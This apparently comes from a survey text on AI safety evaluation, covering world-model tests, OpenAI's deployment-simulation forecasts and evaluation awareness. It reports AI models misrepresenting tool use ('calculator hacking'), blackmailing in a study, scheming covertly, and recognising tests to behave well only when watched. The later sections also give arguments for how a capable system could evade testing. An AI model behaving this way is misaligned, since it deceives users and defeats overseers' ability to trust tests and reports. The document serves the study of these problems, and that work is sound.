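A generated video can look convincing without being accurate. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving world models, Vista and Epona, by giving them 400 clips each, every one with a manoeuvre to carry out, such as a left turn. Another program then identified the manoeuvre in the generated video. Vista scored better on the standard measure of video quality, but it followed the command only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% expected by chance.

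The generated car's average deviation from its commanded path stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. A car braking hard from 100 km/h needs about 3.5 seconds to stop, so neither model would be reliable for the whole stop. These results show that picture quality is a poor substitute for testing control, though two models are too few to show that better pictures generally go with worse control.

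*GigaWorld-1* seems at first to contradict this. Ma and colleagues studied 324,000 generated segments, which make up roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete robot episodes. Their summary puts faithful response to actions above visual realism, but in their data visual fidelity had the highest correlation (0.78) with human ratings of the videos. The rating scale probably explains much of this, because it included visual quality. A video with the correct outcome scored 3 if it looked right and 2 if it didn't, and a video with the wrong outcome scored 1 or 0 on the same basis. A steady background correlated with lower ratings (−0.45), since a model can produce one by ignoring the robot's actions and generating a still picture.

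Developers of driving systems already use world models to compare versions of their software. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), six versions ranked the same in generated video as in tests on real vehicles, both for hazardous lane changes and for late braking. The reported correlations are −0.88 and −0.84. The minus signs would make sense if one measure counts faults and the other gives higher scores for fewer faults. With six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99 in absolute value, so the result is encouraging but very imprecise.

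*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) generates camera video fast enough for a driving system to react to it in real time. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), OmniDreams runs inside a conventional simulator that handles the traffic and physics. This split seems sensible because engineers can inspect the rules of motion, while the learned model supplies the realistic images that hand-built simulators lack. The same survey warns that a world model that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video, and a new driving system could do either.

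Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models, each of which requires the ones before it. The world model must produce coherent video, respond to actions, specify the conditions and run length for which it is valid and reject others, allow testers to trace a failure to the model or the policy, and finally agree with real outcomes. Testers can measure the difference between a generative world model and reality with paired physical trials, and the highest level requires this kind of comparison. Oefinger and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the difference "immeasurable" because no recording exists of an imagined future. But the results of such trials hold only for the conditions tested, and nobody has yet developed a general method for detecting when a world model is operating outside those conditions.

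### How small errors add up

A world model that is accurate for one step can be badly wrong after a thousand. Suppose that, in every situation, its prediction for the next step is within e of the truth in total variation, the distance between two sets of probabilities used earlier to compare tasks. It is then possible to pair the model with reality so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − e, provided they have agreed so far. They agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ. An event can have a different outcome in the two only if they have diverged, so:

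difference in the event's probability ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ

With e = 0.001, the difference can be as large as 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

This limit is a worst case, but it can occur. For example, a robot might have a 0.1% chance of dropping and breaking a glass at each step, while in its world model this never happens. After 1,000 steps, the real robot has a 63% chance of having broken the glass, and the simulated robot has none. Errors reach this limit only if they all hide the same irreversible event. In practice, many errors concern things that don't matter, such as the colour of a wall. Others cancel out, or disappear when the robot looks again and corrects itself.

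Still, a world model that tends to show success where there should be failure makes the sort of one-sided error that approaches the worst case. In the formula, e must also cover every situation the system might reach, including those with almost no training data, where the error could be close to 1.

A world model must be extremely accurate to support a claim that failures are very rare. To keep the possible difference below one in 10,000 over 100 steps, e would have to be about one in a million. By the rule of three, engineers would need about three million recorded steps without an error to show that even one kind of error is that rare. They would also have to describe each step by a few relevant facts, such as whether the robot is still holding the glass, because no generated frame matches a real one in every pixel.

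Experiments with video show similar growth in errors, although they don't measure e. When Ma and colleagues generated 40 seconds of video, the output of several general-purpose models was plausible at first, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Giving a model a memory of earlier frames helped considerably. Eight-second tests like those of the Gemini Robotics Team avoid most of this drift, but they miss any harm that takes longer to develop.

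### Checking an action before the agent takes it

A world model is easier to use as a safety check than as a test environment in one respect, because it has to predict the consequences of only the next action or plan, starting from the real situation. A filter can then block any command whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a design of this kind, called Scientist AI, in 2025. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) describes it as a system that forms theories from evidence and assigns each a probability, but doesn't act on the world. A second component, the inference machine, uses the theories to answer questions, including how likely an action proposed by another AI system is to cause harm.

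Keeping several theories matters when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the maintenance agent wants to delete a staging volume. The evidence gives a 98% probability that the volume is separate from the live data and a 2% probability that it is shared, in which case deleting it would destroy the live data. A model that uses only its most probable theory predicts no harm. Scientist AI would report a 2% risk, and a limit of 0.1% would block the command until someone had checked the volume. But deleting a volume may also delete its backups, as it did when PocketOS lost its database, and the 2% leaves out that danger if neither theory allows for it.

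### A proof about the model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, propose going beyond estimates. Their framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

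For the maintenance agent, the specification might be that the probability of losing live data during a task is at most one in a million. The verifier has to prove that this limit holds for every history the world model allows. Such a proof would cover the 10³⁹ command sequences, of which 10,000 test runs cover only a tiny fraction.

The last part of the verifier's job, "according to the world model", is where the difficulty lies. Let δ be the risk limit that the verifier has proved. If the world model's error per step is at most e, the most anyone can conclude about the real server is:

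real risk ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ

With δ at one in a million, e = 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is again about 9.5%. Nearly all of it comes from the world model, so a better proof would barely lower it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the assurance they provide, and place a black-box simulator learned from data just above having no explicit model. By that standard, the video generators used to test robots would be a very weak basis for a proof.

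### Objections and replies

One response is to make the model a conservative over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that could happen in the real system. A proof then holds even if the model is wrong about how often things happen. However, this makes the agent less useful. If the model treats every unidentified volume as possibly shared, the verifier will reject its deletion. In a company where 2% of 50,000 daily tasks involve such volumes, someone would have to review 1,000 deletions a day, and would probably soon approve them without reading them. The company also needs evidence that the model does allow everything that could happen, which a proof inside the model can't supply.

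Proponents can also put bounds on the model's uncertainty. For example, the model can contain a range of probabilities for a lost connection instead of a single value, and the verifier then has to prove safety for the worst value in that range. This works well for quantities that engineers can measure repeatedly. It helps less with a mechanism nobody has thought of, because widening the range for lost connections doesn't account for deleted backups.

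A third safeguard is monitoring. While the system runs, a program compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler, safer controller when they don't match. Monitoring helps most when warning signs precede the harm. A car that detects an unexpected loss of grip can slow down and stop, but a maintenance agent that has just deleted the wrong volume can't undo the deletion by stopping.

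Worden's broader objection is that most work on world models concerns physical events, but the harm an AI system does may depend on how people react, so the world model also has to represent people and institutions. He is right that this is much harder, so proofs are more promising where engineers know the rules and can define the harm precisely.

He also argues that the world model must consist of conventional software or explicit symbols, because nobody can extrapolate from tests of a neural network to other cases. His example is a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. He says that passing 120 tests shows only that the program works for those 120. This goes too far, because if the testers chose the problems at random, the rule of three limits the error rate on similar problems to about 2.5%, without any theory of how the program works. But the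 limit doesn't apply to problems of another kind or problems that an opponent chooses, and a safety check has to deal with both.

The system under test may act like an opponent even if nobody intends it to. Wang and colleagues note that a program searching for the best plan can favour actions whose results the world model overestimates. Suppose the check wrongly clears 1% of harmful plans. If the agent submits 100 revised versions of a harmful plan, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%, assuming the errors are independent. The company would have to limit the number of attempts or treat a run of rejections as an alarm.

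Work on both designs has continued. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, and Dalrymple designed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. Technical work has produced results for narrower systems. Oefinger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Geng and colleagues verify controllers that steer from camera images. The method combines a world model that has no randomness with reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state the system could enter. A server's permission rules are similarly tractable, so the maintenance company might be able to prove that no command from its agent can reach the live volume, but proving that the agent deletes only files nobody wants would require a model of the people who own them.

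## Forecasting a model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

People are hard to model, but a company whose chatbot has millions of users already has a record of what people type. OpenAI uses its record to forecast how an unreleased model will behave. It takes conversations users had with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how many replies contain a fault. OpenAI used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy.

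Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared its forecasts with what the models did after release.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for help with a household budget, got an answer, and then asked for the total in euros. To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the researchers would use this conversation as follows:

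1. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep everything up to the chosen message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest. Here the prefix could be the first question, GPT-5.2's answer and the request for the total.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply in an environment that resembles ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody is tracking yet.
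4. The researchers add any new fault to their list and freeze the graders. A grader is a fixed set of instructions with which another model, GPT-5 Thinking, decides whether a reply has a particular fault. The share of faulty replies is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the two rates.

Replaying real conversations is attractive mainly because testers don't have to guess what typical use looks like. The test has the same mix of situations as real use a few weeks or months earlier, including the vague requests and abandoned topics that a test writer would probably leave out.

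The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories of fault. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others are kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. The forecasts don't cover business customers, outside developers, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, or users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, because the researchers excluded them.

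Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first, which OpenAI already uses, is to test the model on difficult prompts from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The second is to assume that the new model will have the same failure rates as the previous one.

### Which way the rates will move

Across the three changes of model, 13 of the rates for disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so those prompts gave no direction. Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

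Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't tell whether a forecast belongs to the group with 92% accuracy. The developer can, however, see the size of the forecast change. In the rounded figures published for disallowed content, 12 of the 27 forecasts show a change by a factor of at least 1.5, and 10 of those 12 have the right direction. When the real change was smaller, deployment simulation got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and forecasts from the difficult prompts did so in 9, which is little better than chance.

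It is easier to forecast whether a rate will rise or fall than to forecast the rate itself, because researchers predict the direction by comparing two simulated rates. If the simulation understates both rates, much of the error cancels. For harassment, the simulated rate rose from 27.5 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 38.6 for GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulation correctly predicted an increase, but its rate for GPT-5.1 was far too low.

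### How close the forecast rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

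That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and almost any sensible forecast will therefore correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

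| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

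The method correctly forecast a rise in lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, which anyone assuming no change would have missed. But the method also forecast a large fall in fabricated facts, and the real rate went up.

For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If K of N real replies have a fault and the forecast rate is p, the score is:

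−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. In 11 of 20 categories, deployment simulation scored better than a forecast of no change from the previous model's rates, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test for improvement). Williams and colleagues therefore found no support for their main hypothesis, that the method forecasts better than assuming no change.

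A few categories determined the average because errors about common faults count more in this score. The loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the method.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way favours deployment simulation by construction, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large. Still, a safety team mainly wants warning of large changes, which a forecast of no change can never provide.

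The errors also tended to make GPT-5.4 look safer than it was, with 12 of the 20 forecasts too low and seven too high. A safety factor of 4 would have covered every category except calculator hacking, which needed a factor of 21.

### What the researchers knew when they made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real failure rates until the next day. The team therefore made the forecasts in the main analysis before seeing the outcomes, but those forecasts relied on a change to the simulation made after the model was in use.

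They later found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made deployment simulation look better. Williams and colleagues report the results for all three versions:

| Version | Better than the previous model's rates | Better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
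| Blind forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The only forecasts made before the release did not beat either simpler method by a statistically significant margin. After a correction, the comparison with difficult prompts is just significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers had already seen the outcomes and warn against treating it as confirmation. The forecasts for the three earlier releases were all made after the fact.

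OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also records an early forecast that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected fewer in real use because other safeguards would catch some of them. The blind forecast in April was 36.5, and the graders later found 63.4, so the improved simulation made the forecast less accurate in this category.

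### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error involved a fault first seen in GPT-5.1. The model had learned to use its web browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In the budget example, it might enter the sum into the browser and present the total as something it had looked up. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting credit in training without doing what the developers intended.

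The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the source of such errors, they ran GPT-5.4 again, this time on prefixes from its own conversations after release. This gives two comparisons:

- The simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes, compared with its real rate, measures the error from the environment. The model and the conversations match, so the remaining difference comes from how the simulation runs the model and its tools.
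- The simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, compared with the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's, measures the error from traffic. The environment is the same, and only the conversations differ.

The two errors multiply to give the total error, and they can partly cancel if one is an overestimate and the other an underestimate. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8.

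Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently in the simulation than in ChatGPT, and they have since changed it. Their explanation is plausible because the fault was misuse of a tool, which should depend on how the tool works, but only another blind forecast could show that the change was enough.

A developer can run part of this check before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations, for which the developer already knows the real rates. If the simulation gets the old model's tool use badly wrong, the developer has little reason to trust its forecasts for the new model.

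Using the most recent conversations may also reduce traffic errors. In the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when OpenAI replaced that model. However, OpenAI also changed its models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

The best evidence for the audit that looks for new faults also comes from calculator hacking. When Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the fault, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. But this was an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

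For GPT-5.4, researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and an audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample. The conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption that the audit catches every kind of misaligned behaviour that appears at least ten times.

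### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because most replies are only text. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since.

Williams and colleagues had another AI model write the tools' responses so that the unreleased model would not act on live systems. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools. GPT-5.4 had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. OpenAI also used the first three when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. The simulator could reproduce temporary network faults from the original session and actually run many commands on the copied code.

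To measure realism, the researchers showed another version of GPT-5.4 two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also raised this rate on its own.

This result does not show that the tools responded correctly. Suppose the simulated responses were perfect in 99% of sessions and obviously wrong in the other 1%. A judge who spotted every wrong one and guessed the rest would choose the simulated ending as the real one 49.5% of the time, which is the figure in the study. If the wrong responses all concerned destructive commands, the simulator would be useless for forecasting lost data. Some wrong responses also look normal, such as a routine confirmation after a deletion that erased live data too.

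The original session helps least when the new model does something the old one did not. If GPT-5.4 listed the files in a folder and GPT-5.5 deletes them, the session contains no response to the deletion. The simulator must then rely on the copied code or on similar cases, so its evidence is likely to be weakest for new behaviour.

A better check is to compare the simulation's failure rates with known ones. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, though OpenAI described them in its announcement as only just within the margin of error. The replay also indicated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the evidence is weaker for agents than for chat.

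### How often replayed conversations look like tests

To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations and agent sessions as real use or a test. They also had monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The monitors looked for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any reasoning about oversight or grading, which the researchers call metagaming.

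| Source | Classified as a test | Remarks about being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests of alignment | 99.99–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 61.9–76.0% |
| Traditional tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The traditional tests were often recognisable as tests from their format, such as a request for a file called solution.py. Some real conversations also looked like tests, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

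Models remarked on being tested less often in replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a replay without simulated tools. If so, the rate is low partly because the replay is less realistic.

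A more important limit of the comparison is that GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues a conversation that an older model began. A capable model might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The classifier also assessed whether a conversation was a test, not whether it was live or replayed.

### Public conversations as a substitute

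Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. WildChat's creators gathered these in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams's team replayed 100,000 of the chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

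With WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but too unreliable for a decision about release.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The rates predicted from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. Replaying WildChat conversations led GPT-5.1 to show calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real rate, even though the models in the original chats never had that fault.

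In six categories closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so a model had few chances to misreport a long task.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought. In the main study, hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hiding it matters much more for some faults than for others. For concealed uncertainty, it roughly tripled the error in Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts.

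Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). They suggest that WildChat may reveal tendencies that carry over to dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. The second explanation seems more likely, because a typical WildChat conversation involves little danger.

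They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Replacing that judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this result doesn't rule out the bias.

### Where replay stops working

Replaying conversations can't measure very rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling, but it can't help if the old conversations lack the situations in which the new model fails.

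New uses are a problem for the same reason. If OpenAI gives a model access to users' bank accounts, earlier conversations don't show what people will ask it to do with them. People also give a model harder work once they learn it is more capable, even if it has no new tools. Williams and colleagues therefore caution that success across four fairly similar models is no evidence that the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do.

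Replays can also miss behaviour that develops over a long conversation, because the new model writes only one reply. For example, GPT-5.4 might have a slight tendency to flatter lonely users, who then confide in it more. The replay would not show this escalation, because GPT-5.2 wrote all the earlier replies. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but this may be due to the quality of the simulated users.

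This could partly explain the poor forecast about emotional reliance, although the error is too large for traffic to be the only cause. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4 in long conversations with simulated users and reported in the system card that it outperformed earlier models in all the mental health tests, which appear to include emotional reliance. In real use, the rate of this fault rose to two and a half times GPT-5.2's. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the long tests used deliberately difficult users and counted a fault anywhere in the conversation, but neither the forecast nor the long tests gave warning of the increase.

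A forecast can match the measured rate and still be wrong, because the same graders produce both figures and their mistakes can cancel. If the graders miss half of all cases of hate, the forecast and the measured rate might both be 20 per 100,000 when the true rate is 40. Agreement shows that the simulation predicts what the graders will find, but someone still has to check the graders against careful human judgement.

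For many kinds of deception, the graders depend on a readable chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and can control it better. The card also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, apparently using the same method, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If, to use invented figures, the monitors caught 80% of Sol's faults but only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour. Other tests in the card also favour Astra, but the number of flags alone can't show whether Astra behaved better or its faults were less visible.

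### OpenAI as developer and examiner

OpenAI built the models, supplied the conversations, wrote the graders and scored the forecasts. The public registration lets outsiders check what the researchers predicted, and the paper reports corrections that weakened its case. But nobody outside the company can recalculate the real failure rates from the conversations.

No independent replication seems to have been published. Outside researchers could repeat the WildChat replays, but they couldn't check the forecasts without the real rates, which only the developer has. Another AI company could repeat the whole study with its own users' conversations. An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could choose some of the categories, have people regrade a sample of real and replayed replies, and record the forecasts before the model reaches any users.

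## Systems that recognise a test, and tests that reach real systems

Even an auditor who regraded every reply would have to assume that the system behaves in the test as it will in deployment, and that nothing it does in the test reaches the outside world. Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Two agents with the same clean record

Suppose the maintenance company tests two agents on the 10,000 simulated tasks. The careful agent never makes an unauthorised deletion. The selective agent makes none when it recognises a test, but makes one in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real. If the selective agent recognises every simulated task, neither agent makes an unauthorised deletion during the test. On live servers, at 50,000 tasks a day, the selective agent would make 1,000 daily.

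More runs would not help, because both agents are certain to produce a clean record, and so the record gives no reason to think the company has one rather than the other. The rule of three doesn't apply here because it requires live tasks to be drawn from the same mix as the simulated ones. For the selective agent, every simulated task has a feature that no live task has. The total variation distance between the two mixes is therefore 1, and the limit on the deployment rate is 100%.

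Partial recognition weakens the evidence by degrees. Let r be the share of simulated tasks that the agent recognises as tests, and h its failure rate in tasks it takes to be real. The test measures (1 − r)h, so 10,000 clean runs give:

h ≤ 0.03% / (1 − r)

| Share of tests recognised | Limit on the failure rate in tasks taken to be real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 3% |
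| 99.97% | 100% |

An agent could acquire this habit without any plan to deceive, for example if its training penalised careless deletions only in environments that resembled the tests. A model that recognises a test may also behave worse in it than in deployment, taking risks it would avoid if its actions had consequences.

### How well models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked them to classify each one. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95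 for sessions with agents.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including some from tests that developers use in recent system cards. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model had the top score in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Developers have since released more capable models, which would probably score higher.

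The baseline in this study is above 0.5 because agent sessions made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests. A rule that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60.

Li and colleagues also found that a model's score depends on which questions researchers ask it. A set chosen for one model could lower another model's score by up to 0.08, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. This effect remained when the researchers had another model rewrite up to nine messages at the end of a conversation. That matters for OpenAI's replay method because an older model wrote the earlier replies.

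An AUROC can't simply replace r in the formula, because a model can recognise nearly all tests if it also mistakes many real sessions for tests. Suppose the selective agent treats 99% of simulated tasks and 60% of live ones as possible tests. It is then careless in only 40% of live tasks, but after 10,000 clean runs its overall failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which is 40 times the limit that the rule of three suggests.

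### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly. They treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, which seems reasonable if the models answer honestly. Neither they nor earlier researchers have tested that assumption.

A model may also mention a test without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of runs in its tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't reason before they answer make these remarks less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of the test. The rate of remarks is therefore only a lower limit on how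 often models recognise a test.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of six models. In all six, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

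Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information its user would want, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found causal evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in deployment. In the blackmail study, too, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

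*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary results. Knecht and colleagues found that a reasoning model's remark that it is being tested has little effect on its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. The split in the blackmail study is only a correlation, and whatever made the scenario look artificial in some runs may also have made blackmail less likely. Schoen's evidence is stronger on this point but comes from particular models and tests.

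A high recognition score removes the usual reason for believing that a model will behave in deployment as it did in the test, so the developer has to supply another reason. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A high score doesn't prove on its own, however, that a clean test record is misleading.

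### Whether a capable system can always tell

Some writers think better tests can only postpone the problem. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a proposal to move an AI system through a series of ever larger simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. The supplement predicts that a superintelligent system would know when it had, because the real world contains far more computing power than it takes to run the system, has a plausible history of how people came to build it, and reacts in ways that nobody could fake. If the system made a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion trades by intelligent people might follow within a day, and testers could generate that many responses only if most of them were foolish.

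This argument is persuasive for a system far more intelligent than its testers, but it doesn't establish when models will become that intelligent. A system that can recognise the real world when given plenty of time to explore may still be unsure whether a ten-minute task is real.

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* makes an argument that doesn't assume superintelligence. It considers a system that is about as competent as a human expert, has goals that conflict with people's interests, plans ahead, and knows roughly how developers test. Such a system can behave well by default and pursue its own goals only in situations that would cost more to fake convincingly than any tester would plausibly pay. It doesn't have to find a flaw in its surroundings to do this.

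Suppose someone tells the system that they control a country's nuclear weapons and asks whether to threaten the world with them. Anyone could type that in a minute, so the system should assume it is a test. But suppose instead that the system is helping an AI company develop its next model, and can read years of research notes, run experiments and write to colleagues who answer sensibly. Someone faking this situation would have to make all of it consistent, because a single mistake would be enough for the system to recognise the test. The essay predicts that powerful systems will regularly be in such situations, because companies build them to do important work.

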